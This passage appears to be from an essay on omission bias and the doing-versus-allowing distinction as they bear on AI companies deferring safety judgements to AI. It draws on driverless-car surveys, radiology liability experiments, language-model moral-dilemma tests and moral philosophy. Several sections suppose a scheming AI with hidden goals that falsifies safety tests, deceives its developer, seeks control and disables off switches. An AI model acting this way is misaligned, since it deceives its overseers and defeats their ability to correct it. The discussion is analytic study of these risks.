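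Liu, Wang and Vincent extended the survey to South Korea in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. For deaths, the ratio averaged 5.5 there and 4.7 in China. For accidents that only damaged property, it was 3.5 in both countries. A ratio of 5 means people count a death in a self-driving car's crash about as heavily as five deaths in human drivers' crashes. The ratio doesn't compare harm by action with harm by omission, because both groups were judging harm from cars on the road.

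In two further studies, Liu and colleagues asked students to imagine riding with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, each described as having the average safety record of human drivers. Chinese students rated the risk of the self-driving car as less acceptable, at 4.71 on a ten-point scale against 5.44 for the taxi driver. Lower trust statistically accounted for the difference, but fear did not, although the students felt much more fear about the self-driving car. Korean students answered in the same way. Another group of Korean students, told that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver, accepted its risk as readily as that of a human-driven taxi but were still more afraid of it.

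Students who distrust self-driving cars may not have believed that the car was as safe as the researchers said. Someone who is told the risk is 10% but suspects it is 30% will demand a lower figure before going ahead, even if they give every death the same weight. People could also doubt an estimate of the risk of deferring to an AI, especially if it came from the company that wants to defer.

The surveys also show that an existing practice benefits from not needing approval, because people live with risks they would reject if someone proposed them as new. Half of the Korean respondents would accept a yearly death rate from human drivers of at most about 1 in 100,000, but the actual rate was about 8.5 in 100,000. In China, the actual rate was roughly ninety times the acceptable one. People may be bad at interpreting such small numbers, but the gap is large. Safety research by humans has the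 same advantage, since nobody requires human researchers to show that they keep the risk from AI below some acceptable level before they continue.

People do sometimes blame a machine for doing too little. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes a power cut in San Francisco during which Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road, because their failsafe makes them stop and ask when in doubt. Nobody was hurt, but a city supervisor called for a hearing and local news covered the story. By comparison, about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day.

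People may refuse a machine for reasons other than its safety. According to UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*, more than six in ten Americans leaned against riding in a driverless car or ruled it out, and about 85% expected such cars to destroy driving jobs. Other recent studies examine how much weight people give to responsibility. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,032 Koreans chose among self-driving cars that differed in their safety, in who was liable for accidents and in the ethical rules they followed in a crash. In *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 6,200 Koreans to divide the fault for traffic accidents. They varied whether the defendant's vehicle had a human driver and whether an autonomous one had technology, such as an infrared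 camera, for preventing accidents at night. Their design can show whether people blame machines more than human drivers, but not whether people would rather leave a machine switched off than switch it on.

### Doctors who overrule an AI

Experiments with mock jurors, who read about a case and decide whether someone is liable, suggest that people do not simply prefer human judgement, which would make them lenient towards a doctor who rejects an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) gave each participant one of four stories in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, the 2,000 American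 participants were less likely to hold the doctor liable for accepting the AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not reduce the doctor's perceived liability to a comparable degree.

In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*, participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions an AI had missed it too, and in others the AI had found it. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a post by AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, gives the results for the 1,334 American adults who took part. For the brain bleed, 50.0% held the radiologist liable when the AI had missed it and 72.9% when the AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

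The radiologist makes the same mistake of omission in every version, but people judged it more harshly when a machine had offered a way to avoid it. Someone who does not trust an AI may therefore escape blame only as long as nobody can show what the AI would have done. If a company's managers ignored a safety AI's warning of a catastrophe, the public would probably blame them rather than bad luck.

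Jurors in these experiments knew that the AI had been right, but a radiologist has to decide without knowing. The jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms. The share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when jurors were told that half of the AI's findings were wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that stating the AI's error rates reduced the tendency to judge radiologists more severely. A developer that rejects an AI's advice on safety would have a similar defence if it could show that the AI was often wrong. But hardly anyone has the track record needed to calculate an error rate for judgements about whether a new system is safe to build.

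Bernstein also warned, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), that missing something an AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved. This risk gives hospitals a reason not to install the AI, and AI developers a reason not to ask their systems for warnings they might have to ignore.

Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reviewing the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The radiologist missed the bleed in both cases, so jurors seem to have treated the second look as evidence of care. AJMC (2026), a medical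 news outlet, notes that nobody knows whether a second look would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

All these participants judged other people's decisions. Doctors who expect such judgements have a reason to follow the machine even when they think it is wrong, and so does anyone at an AI company who expects to answer for overruling an AI.

### Blame for delegating

Handing the whole decision to a machine may also reduce blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) had 149 people at a German university solve ten visual puzzles. Each person then chose whether another participant's pay would depend on the chooser's own answers or on a substitute's. The substitute was another person for about half of the choosers, and for the rest it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to perform as well as the people in the room.

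Participants could also reward or punish the person responsible for their pay by up to four euros, setting a separate amount for each choice and outcome. After a failure, people who had relied on their own answers received an average reward of 8.53 units, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received 12.96, a difference of about 44 cents at ten units to the euro. Delegating to a human made no significant difference after a failure (8.26 units against 7.29). After a success, delegating made no significant difference.

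The result is fragile because the difference for the algorithm was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether algorithms shift blame more than human substitutes do. They call for replications in other settings. If the finding holds, omission bias should be weaker when the harmful act is handing control to a machine. This would fit the evidence from other decisions that people judge indirect harm less harshly than direct harm.

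People did not seem to anticipate the leniency. In the experiment, 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a human, again a difference within chance, and the participants who thought they had made the most mistakes were the most likely to delegate. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) reports that participants delegated to an AI 38% of the time when the delegation was visible and 42% when it was hidden, which suggests that people may even expect delegation to count against them. An official who expects public blame for deferring might also hesitate, though a difference of four percentage points is small.

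In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who had more confidence in an AI's accuracy were much more likely to delegate to it. New evidence moved their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, prescribes. A developer who updates this slowly would be reluctant to defer to an AI that had earned trust and slow to stop trusting one that had lost it, even without omission bias.

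*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a reason to refuse to rely on AI that does not involve bias. In its mathematical model, a person can make a decision or leave it to an AI that does not fully tailor its choice to that person's preferences. If the AI's errors average zero across problems, people with unusual preferences lose more by delegating, so they delegate less. A company or government with uncommon views about acceptable risk could therefore sensibly refuse to defer to an AI that others are right to trust.

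### Four biases that look alike

A person who refuses to rely on a machine may be showing omission bias, algorithm aversion or neither. Someone who relies on it too much may have automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily, or may have omission bias if the machine is already running. Action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing, can lead to too little or too much reliance. Each of these biases can be revealed by a particular comparison.

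| Bias | What it favours | A comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission bias | The option that takes no action | Keep the AI and the risks the same, but change which option happens if nobody acts. The person chooses to do nothing both times. |
| Action bias | The option that takes an action | Make the same change. The person intervenes both times. |
| Algorithm aversion | A human over a machine | Replace the AI with an equally reliable human expert. The person becomes more willing to defer. |
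| Automation bias | Whatever the machine recommends | Give one group a wrong recommendation from the AI and let another group decide from the same evidence without it. The first group makes the mistake more often. |

Most of the evidence from cars comes from the comparison that reveals algorithm aversion. The radiology studies concern pressure towards automation bias, because a doctor who fears liability has a reason to agree with the machine. Feier and colleagues also cite research on emergency evacuations in which people trusted robots too much, so aversion to machines is not universal.

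The biases can also mask each other. Suppose a safety committee has both algorithm aversion and omission bias, in a company where AI agents already make most safety judgements. Algorithm aversion would push the committee to take those judgements back, and omission bias would push it to leave them alone. If the two are about equally strong, the committee will look unbiased. In a company that has not yet handed these judgements to AI, both biases would push the committee to refuse.

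### When withdrawing trust is the act

Omission bias discourages deferring to an AI only when deferring requires an action. Suppose two companies face the same risks and have the same act–omission weight, k = 2, meaning that each counts a catastrophe caused by acting twice as heavily as one caused by not acting. Humans make the safety judgements at the first company, and an AI already makes them at the second. The chance of catastrophe is d if the AI makes these judgements and w if humans do.

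The first company must act to defer, so it defers only if 2d ≤ w. The second must act to stop deferring, so it stops only if 2w ≤ d. If w is 10%, the first company will not defer until d falls to 5%, and the second will not stop deferring until d rises to 20%. Between those figures, each company keeps its current arrangement. A company that weighed acts and omissions equally would switch at 10%, whichever arrangement it started with. The same bias therefore makes the first company too cautious at a d of 7% and the second too trusting at 15%.

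The leading developers seem to be moving from the first situation towards the second, since Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI agents do a growing share of their research. Outsiders can do little to check these reports, and both companies have an interest in appearing advanced. A company on this path could reach a point where taking work back from AI would mean reassigning people, rebuilding skills and delaying projects, which are all conspicuous acts.

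Some of the reluctance to withdraw would then be reasonable, because those drawbacks are real. What counts as acting also depends partly on procedure. A company that trains a new model every few months has to decide each time whether to put it in charge, and if a rule required a signature for each new model, continuing to defer would again be an act. People may also see a return to human control as the normal, safe choice even when it takes effort. Ritov and Baron found that people favoured whichever option required no action, but they studied choices about things like loan schemes, and no experiment has shown the same pattern with AI.

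### Asking an AI whether to trust AI

A developer that cannot settle the question might ask an AI, but the AI's advice may be biased in the same way. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from text that people wrote. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder found a stronger omission bias in these models than in people when both faced moral dilemmas. The 2025 study used only 13 pairs of stories.

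Lee and colleagues built a larger test of 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions and the model must say whether to have the deer killed. In the second, the friend is about to kill it and the model must say whether to stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live will answer "no" and then "yes". A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and answering "yes" both times as action bias.

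Across 13 models, the share of dilemmas with two "no" answers ranged from 6% to 55%. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49% for the small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 11% for the large one. A low rate didn't always mean that a model was unbiased. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave two "no" answers to only 6% of the dilemmas, but two "yes" answers to 23%, more than any other model.

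These rates come from dilemmas that Lee and colleagues selected to bring out the bias. They had a language model answer each dilemma in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the dilemmas on which at least two of the five consistently wanted opposite outcomes. Eight of the models showed omission bias in 30% of the selected dilemmas on average, against 17% in a random sample from the full set. Moral views also conflict on whether to defer to an AI, so the higher figure may be more relevant. But Lee and colleagues did not test people on the same dilemmas, so their results don't show whether the models were more biased than humans. The models are also older than any system a company would now consider putting in charge of safety.

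The researchers then tried four ways of reducing the bias. The table shows average results for the eight models.

| What the model had to do | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, then answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
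| Answer, imagine the reverse situation, then answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Reasoning before answering more than halved the omission bias, but part of the improvement came from models switching to two "yes" answers. The share of inconsistent answers of either kind fell only from 36% to 28%. The two methods in which models gave a tentative answer first increased the bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts by preferring inaction may then justify that preference.

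A developer should therefore be wary of a single answer from a model about whether to hand safety judgements to an AI. If the answer is no, the developer can start a separate conversation, describe a company where the AI already makes those judgements, and ask whether to take them back. If the answer is no again, the model has recommended opposite arrangements for the same risks, and its advice gives the developer no reason to choose either. Asking the model to imagine the reversed situation within one conversation would be a poor substitute, because that instruction worked badly in the experiment.

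Consistent answers would not show that the advice was honest, because a scheming AI seeking control could recommend deference in both versions. It would then look less biased than a well-meaning model that hesitated.

Omission bias would also matter after the developer defers to an AI. An AI that supervises the training of its successors has to decide when to stop a run that is going wrong, and stopping requires an action while continuing does not. Nobody has tested whether models that don't act to save the deer would also let a dangerous training run continue.

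## Whether deferring to an AI counts as doing harm or allowing it

The difference between acting and not acting, which omission bias concerns, is not the same as the difference between doing and allowing harm. A person can do harm without acting or allow it by acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* cites the philosopher Philippa Foot's example of an actor who fails to turn up. He does nothing, but most people would say that he spoils the performance. A benefactor who calls her lawyer to cancel the payments that feed a starving child does act, yet she seems only to let the child die. Philosophers dispute such examples, but because of them it is unsafe to assume that whoever acted did the harm and whoever didn't act allowed it.

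People who refuse to defer to an AI often assume that deferring would do harm if it went wrong, whereas withholding deference could only allow harm. Five cases test that assumption:

- A company defers to an AI that it built, and the AI, which has hidden goals, does harm.
- A company withholds deference and goes on building, and its own poorly understood successor system does harm.
- A company withholds deference, and another developer's system does harm that the company's AI would have prevented.
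- A government forbids companies to defer, and a harm follows that deference would have prevented.
- An earlier rule puts an AI in charge on a set date unless someone objects. Nobody objects, and the AI does harm.

Whether a harm would have happened anyway doesn't determine whether someone did it or allowed it. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder illustrates this with the story of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time, but Franz still killed the man. Similarly, if a company releases a dangerous AI because a rival was about to release one just as bad, the rival's plans may affect what the company should do, but they don't turn harm the company did into harm it allowed.

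Good intentions and uncertainty don't turn doing harm into allowing it. A driver who fatally hits someone without noticing has still killed her. A poisoner whose dose had a 20% chance of failing has also killed, if the victim dies. So a company cannot claim that it merely allowed a catastrophe because it meant well or the risk was only 10%.

### Four accounts of the distinction

Foot treats a harm as the end of a sequence of events and asks whether it is "a sequence that we originate or one that we allow to continue" (quoted in Woollard 2024, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*). She distinguishes four ways a person can be related to the sequence, and a cart on a hill above a village can illustrate them. Someone who sets the cart rolling initiates the sequence, and someone who pushes it on when it would have come to rest sustains it. Both do harm. Someone who kicks away a rock that would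 have stopped the cart enables the harm, and someone who could put a rock in its path but leaves it clear forbears to prevent the harm. On Foot's view these two merely allow it. Woollard considers the account promising but incomplete, because it needs a further explanation of what makes something part of a sequence.

Jonathan Bennett instead classifies a person's contribution to a harm by looking at everything they could have done at the time. The contribution is positive, which roughly means doing harm, if most of those options would not have led to the harm, and negative, which roughly means allowing it, if most of them would have. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, since almost anything else he could have done would have left it alive. Someone who leaves a slug in the path of a car lets it die, since only a few of his possible movements would have saved it.

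Warren Quinn objected to Bennett's account with the case of Henry. If Henry stays perfectly still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement would prevent this, so on Bennett's account Henry does harm by staying still, although most people would say that he allows it. Bennett replied that people wrongly take stillness as a sign of allowing because staying still is so rarely the only behavior that leads to a harm.

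Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, holds that a person does harm if the contribution of theirs that most directly explains it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is a failure to act. He adds that the action can be an object's. Suppose you are on a train to rescue five people from death, and you see someone trapped on the track. You could stop the train, but you let it run on to reach the five. Quinn says you kill the person on the track, although you haven't moved, because you control the train and want it to go on. If you had failed to stop it for some other reason and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would only have let the person die.

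Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* returns to Foot's sequences, arguing that someone does harm when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts leads from her behaviour to the harm. A fact is substantial if it is positive (something is the case, rather than not the case) or if it goes against what everybody takes for granted. Suppose Bob has a snakebite and pushes a boulder off the road to reach the hospital, and the boulder rolls down the slope and crushes Victor. Every link between Bob's push and Victor's death is a positive fact, so Bob does harm. Now suppose the boulder is already rolling, and Bob drives on instead of parking his car in its path. He is connected to the death only by the negative fact that his car wasn't there, so he merely allows it.

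Ownership matters to Woollard because she thinks our bodies and belongings are ours only if other people may not intrude on them and we don't always have to put them at other people's service. A missing barrier is normally just a condition that lets a sequence leading to harm continue. But if the barrier belonged to the victim, its absence can become part of that sequence, so someone who removes it can do harm rather than merely allow it.

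Woollard has extended her account to driverless cars. Applying any of the four accounts to deference takes some judgement, so the verdicts in the table are the most natural readings but are not settled.

| Conduct | Foot | Bennett | Quinn | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring to one's own AI, which has hidden goals and does harm | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing, if the AI's conduct counts as the company's |
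| Withholding deference and building a successor that does harm | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing, on the same condition |
| Withholding deference while another developer's system does harm | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Forbidding deference that would have prevented harm | Allowing, by enabling | Doing | Doing | Depends on whom the protection belonged to |
| Not objecting when deference takes effect automatically | Allowing, unless the company started the process | Allowing | Doing if the company wants the deference, otherwise allowing | Probably doing if the rule is the company's own |

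### When the AI has goals of its own

If an AI causes a catastrophe, a company that built it and deferred to it seems to have done harm on every account of the distinction. The company started the sequence by training the AI and giving it the power to act. Most of the company's other options that day would not have led to the disaster. Its contribution was an action, and positive facts link it to the victims: the company puts the AI in charge, the AI falsifies the safety tests, and a dangerous successor goes into use.

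Deferring to an AI is hard to classify as doing harm because the AI may itself be an agent. If a museum hires a guard with excellent references who turns out to be a thief, the guard steals the paintings and the museum makes the theft possible. Similarly, a scheming AI chooses its own aims, deceives the company and does what the company would have forbidden, so perhaps the company only enabled the harm.

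Foot treats enabling as a way of allowing harm, while Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat it as a separate category, in which a person does something relevant to the harm but no complete causal process connects that act with it. They argue that people can be morally required to make greater sacrifices to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and greater sacrifices to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it. In an empirical study with Matthew Lindauer, they found that people also treat removing a barrier as different from both doing and allowing harm. If deferring to an AI is enabling harm, a developer has a weaker reason to avoid it than if it is doing harm, but a stronger reason than if it is merely allowing harm.

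Whether the AI's conduct separates the company from the harm depends partly on whether the AI is an agent. Woollard sets out the positions on this for driverless cars. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves hold that such machines are closer to natural disasters than to people, because acting for a reason requires beliefs or desires, which require consciousness. The philosopher Christian List thinks that such machines can have beliefs and desires, and that engineers could one day build some that are morally responsible. If Talbot and colleagues are right, there is no second agent between the company and the harm, and the company seems to be in the position of someone who starts a dangerous machine. They doubt that deploying a machine that will kill someone is less wrong than killing her oneself, but they have in mind a programmer who wants the killing, whereas nobody chose a scheming AI's hidden goals.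 That lack of intent affects how much to blame the company, but a careless driver can also kill someone without wanting to.

Sven Nyholm argues that when humans can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, human and machine act together, with the human in charge, and the human can be held responsible for the result. This fits partial deference well, but it fits full deference to a scheming AI badly, because the off switch may no longer work. Taken alone, the view would also have the odd consequence that the more control a company gave away, the weaker the grounds would be for calling the resulting harm its own. It seems better to look back to the company's decision to give up control.

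Woollard doubts that existing concepts settle the matter. People have long treated a car as an extension of its driver, so a driver who freezes as her car skids into a pedestrian counts as doing harm even though she does not act. No such understanding exists yet for autonomous machines, and society may have to agree on one. It could treat the owner or maker as doing what the machine does, or treat the machine as if it were an agent with its own duty not to do harm. She rules out only the conclusion that nobody's duty not to harm applies. A driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital must not drive over a pedestrian trapped in the road, and the simplest explanation is that driving on would be doing harm.

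A company that defers to an AI is most plausibly enabling harm, rather than doing it, when it did not make the AI. An outside evaluator that wrongly declares another company's system safe, and so gets the monitors restraining it removed, has helped remove a barrier to a threat somebody else created. A company that removes the monitors from its own AI has also removed a barrier, but it created the threat too, since the AI's hidden goals came from the company's training. It resembles someone who parks a cart at the top of a hill, wedges a rock under the wheel and later takes the rock away, and most people would say that person sent the cart down the hill.

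Bennett's account gives companies in a race an excuse that the other accounts don't. Howard-Snyder describes an assassin, Sassan, who shoots Victor while a second assassin stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Because Victor would have died after most of the things Sassan could have done, Bennett's test classes the shooting as negative, much like allowing. The same goes for a company that defers to a dangerous AI when a rival would otherwise have caused the same catastrophe. Bennett replied that Sassan caused Victor to die at that moment rather than later. Howard-Snyder then changed the story so that the second assassin would have killed Victor at exactly the same time. Sassan obviously kills Victor, so the example is better evidence against Bennett's test than for the company's excuse.

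### When the company's own successor does the harm

Suppose instead that the company keeps safety judgements with humans and carries on building. The humans approve a successor they don't understand, and it causes a catastrophe. The company built and deployed that system, just as it built the AI it could have deferred to. Any argument that a system's hidden goals mean the company only enabled the harm applies equally to both systems. The company therefore cannot count a catastrophe after deference as harm it did while counting one caused by the successor as harm it allowed.

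Saying that the company "withheld deference" hides the fact that it did harm by building something, because the phrase describes only what the company left undone. Its reliance on human judgement didn't hurt anyone until it also built something. If it had stopped building, it would not have done this harm, although it might still have allowed other harms.

Not deferring to the AI contributes separately to the harm when the AI would have caught the successor's flaws, because the company then fails to prevent a harm that it is in the course of causing. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm. Unruh explains it in *Letting Climate Change* with a case from Jason Hanna. This morning an agent put poison in a teapot from which someone drinks every afternoon, and he will die unless she warns him now. Keeping quiet isn't itself a killing, but it makes her poisoning of the teapot a killing.

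Two variations suggest that letting oneself do harm falls between doing harm and allowing it. In the first, the agent can either warn her victim or save two drowning strangers. Most people think she should warn the victim, although that saves fewer lives, so her failure to warn him seems worse than an ordinary failure to rescue. In the second, two people will drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over a stranger trapped on the road. Most people think she must not do this, so letting herself kill two people seems less bad than killing one now.

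Unruh considers treating a failure to prevent harm from one's own earlier or later conduct as a kind of doing that stretches over time, with extra weight for what a person does now. She prefers to treat it as an unusual kind of allowing, made worse by the agent's connection with that conduct, partly because people owe something special to those they have wronged by putting them at risk. She admits that defenders still have to show why this should outweigh a larger number of lives. Otherwise, the intuition that a person may prevent such harm instead of saving more strangers may amount to a wish to keep one's own hands clean. The intuition is surprisingly strong even under uncertainty. In one of her cases, the agent isn't sure whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea, while five strangers have certainly swallowed arsenic. Unruh finds it intuitive that the agent may pour away the tea instead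 of helping the strangers, even if she is only 75% sure that she poisoned it.

Unruh argues that companies and governments, like individuals, can let themselves do harm if they persist over time and can be identified as the agent behind both the earlier act and the later omission. A city council that bought cheap, faulty railway switches years ago lets itself do harm if it refuses to replace them, even if its members have changed. A campaign group that could have pressed for new switches, but had no part in buying the faulty ones, only allows harm.

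A company whose own successor is becoming dangerous is like the council. It has a stronger duty to stop that system than to stop a rival's, and so a stronger reason to defer to an AI that could help. But the case of the stranger on the road limits this reason. Letting its successor do harm is less bad than doing new harm, so deferring is harder to justify if it would itself put other people in serious danger.

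Once it has deferred, the company may face a puzzle that Unruh also takes from Hanna. An agent has started a threat that will kill five people. She presses a button that saves them but will kill one other person, then finds a second button that would undo the effect of the first. If she presses it, she lets herself kill five, and if she doesn't, she lets herself kill one. Hanna thinks defenders of the doctrine would tell her to press it, because pressing the first button was wrong and she should undo a wrong act when she easily can. Unruh replies that the five are now safe and that it may be wrong to put them in danger again. A company that defers to an AI to contain its own successor, and then begins to doubt the AI, faces a choice between the same two kinds of harm. Unruh argues that the doctrine of doing and allowing does not settle this choice. The doctrine also does not settle whether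 the company may deliberately make the arrangement irreversible beforehand, which she compares to a third button that disables the second.

### When another developer's system does the harm

The familiar view of withholding as allowing harm fits best when a rival's system causes the catastrophe. The rival started the sequence, and the first company failed to block it with a barrier that would have come from its own AI and work. Most of what the first company could have done would not have stopped the disaster. It doesn't control the rival's system, so Quinn's exception for the train doesn't apply, even if the company secretly welcomes the rival's disgrace.

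The details can change this verdict. If the rival built its system from methods or model files that the company supplied, the company's conduct is part of the sequence leading to the harm. The verdict could also change if the company had announced that its AI was guarding a power grid and the operators had dismissed their own guards. Failing to provide that protection would go against what people took for granted, so on Woollard's account the failure could be a substantial fact, and the company might count as doing harm.

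Allowing harm is also different from having nothing to do with it. The subjects in the omission bias experiments who asked what would have happened in their absence seem to confuse the two, which Bennett called a muddle. Someone who could have prevented a harm and didn't has made a choice that can be judged morally, while someone who wasn't there has not. A company that holds a trustworthy AI in reserve while a rival's system runs uncontrolled has made such a choice, whether we call it doing harm or allowing it.

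### When a government forbids deference

The accounts disagree most sharply about a government ban. A government that orders companies to switch off a protective AI removes a barrier to harm. Foot classes this as enabling harm, which she counts as a way of allowing it. Quinn and Bennett count removing a barrier as doing harm, because the harm then results from something the person does.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (McMahan, 1993) holds that removing a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if the person who removes the barrier also provided it, and if it either needs continuing effort from that person or hasn't yet begun to work. Otherwise, removing it does harm. McMahan imagines a donor who learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away a tenth of his income to save people in a poor village.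 If the donor phones to stop the payment, he only lets them die, because the money is his and has not yet reached them. In another case, a firefighter places a net beneath someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy takes it away. The enemy kills the jumper, because the net wasn't his and was already working without further help.

A government that ran its own protective AI at continuing expense and then shut it down would resemble the donor. A government that orders a company to switch off the company's own AI resembles the enemy in the respect that matters to McMahan, since it did not provide the protection. Samuel Rickless thinks that the enemy's malice distorts people's reaction to the story of the net, and that removing a barrier to an existing threat always counts as allowing harm. A government that bans deference out of caution has no malice, so on his view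 the comparison with the enemy proves little. Matthew Hanser puts such conduct in a separate category, preventing people from being saved, which is normally no worse than allowing harm but becomes worse if the means of rescue belong to someone else.

Most bans would come earlier, before any AI was protecting anyone. A close parallel came up in 2026 in online comments on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which argues that, for people now alive, even a high risk of catastrophe from superintelligence is often worth taking. One reader wrote that regulation to pause AI would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. Another objected that the word "harm" put an unfair burden on those who want regulation, because policies that do harm have to meet a higher standard than policies that fail to avert it. Patients can sue a factory whose emissions gave them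 cancer, the objector said, but they can't sue a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure.

The first reader answered that a government that blocks research by force is different from a scientist who stops. Someone who prevented an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head, for example, would harm the patient. The objector agreed that the patient would be harmed, but said force was not the reason, because a surgeon who walked away mid-operation would harm the patient too. If the government forced a scientist to retire, the objector argued, he would be a victim, but the people his discoveries might have cured would not, because they had no right to his labour unless public money had already paid for it. The objector later conceded that anyone who dies is harmed, but still held that the disease is responsible, not the regulator.

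Being able to sue someone is a poor test of whether they did harm, because it shows only that they had a duty. Parents who let their children starve, for example, break their duty to feed them by letting them die. The surgeon who walks away is a mixed case, because he made the wound he leaves open. Apart from these examples, the two readers disagree on the same point as the philosophers. Like Quinn, the first cares that the regulator acts. The second cares whether the patients had a claim to what the regulator took away, which is closer to McMahan, Hanser and Woollard.

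On the second reader's approach, the timing and terms of a ban matter. Suppose a company has finished testing a protective AI, has promised its protection to the public and plans to switch it on next week. A government that forbids this is like a stranger who phones the accountant and cancels someone else's gift. McMahan's first condition fails, so the government seems to do harm. Woollard's account also suggests this, because the company has already set the protection aside for the public's use. If the government instead rules out deference years before any trustworthy AI exists, there is no protection to remove and nobody has a claim to it. The government then looks more like someone who discourages a possible donor from earning money, though it may still have made a serious mistake and its citizens may have lost a great deal.

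Delayed cures also differ from blocked deference in the source of the danger. People die of a disease without the cure, but without deference they may die because of an AI that some company built. That company does the harm whether the ban on deference counts as doing harm or allowing it. A government that permits the dangerous system and forbids the protective one contributes to the harm in two ways.

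### When deference happens by default

Omission bias leads people to favour deference that takes effect automatically, but making deference automatic doesn't so easily turn doing harm into allowing it. A company that adopts a rule putting an AI in charge on a certain date has started a process, and its later silence lets that process run. On Foot's view, the company cannot say that it merely allowed the resulting harm, because the sequence began with its own agency. Even on Bennett's account, adopting the rule was a positive contribution if most of what the company could have done that day would not have led to the harm. By the reasoning that applies to Unruh's council, the company has let itself do harm.

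Safety committee members who inherit the rule, by contrast, didn't start the process, and if only a formal objection would stop it, almost everything else they might do would let it continue. Foot and Bennett would both say that they allow the harm. On Bennett's account, though, they would be doing harm if nearly anything they did counted as an objection. If the procedure lapsed unless every member stayed silent, for example, their silence would do harm in the same way as Henry's stillness while the dust settles.

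For Quinn, it matters why the committee stays silent. If its members let the deadline pass because they think it wise to put the AI in charge, they do any harm that results, even though they never wanted anyone hurt. They control the process and want it to continue, like the passenger who lets a train run over one person so that it can reach and save five others. If they were busy with something else and forgot the deadline, and would have been glad for a colleague to object, they only allow the harm. The forgetful committee may still be more to blame, because Quinn's claim is about how much it takes to justify the conduct, not about how much blame it deserves.

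Woollard doesn't think that control and intention settle such cases. In her example, a man watches a log roll towards his enemy and could easily stop it, but does nothing because he wants the enemy hurt. Even so, he seems only to allow the harm. The driver who freezes in the skidding car intends nothing and still does harm, because people see the car as an extension of her. On this reasoning, it matters whether the rule counts as the company's instrument, as a car is its driver's, or as something separate from it, like the log. A rule that the company wrote and can cancel looks more like the car, while a default that a regulator imposed on it looks more like the log.

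### What the accounts agree on

With the qualifications already given, three verdicts hold on all four accounts. A company that defers to its own AI does harm if the AI causes a catastrophe. It also does harm if it does not defer and its own successor system causes a catastrophe. If it does not defer and an independent rival's system causes the catastrophe, it allows harm. We can be more confident that the first two cases get the same verdict than that either counts as doing harm, because an AI's own agency weakens both verdicts or neither. Whether a ban does harm depends on which account one accepts, and so does whether people who let an existing rule take effect do harm or allow it.

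A company therefore can't work out how much harm it would do just by asking whether it defers. In the invented example with a 10% risk on each side, six percentage points of the risk from deferring came from an untrustworthy AI, and the other four remained when the AI was trustworthy. Suppose for simplicity that the company would do the harm in the six and only allow it in the four, and that it counts harm it does twice as heavily as harm it allows. The weighted risk of deferring is then 2 × 6 + 4 = 16.

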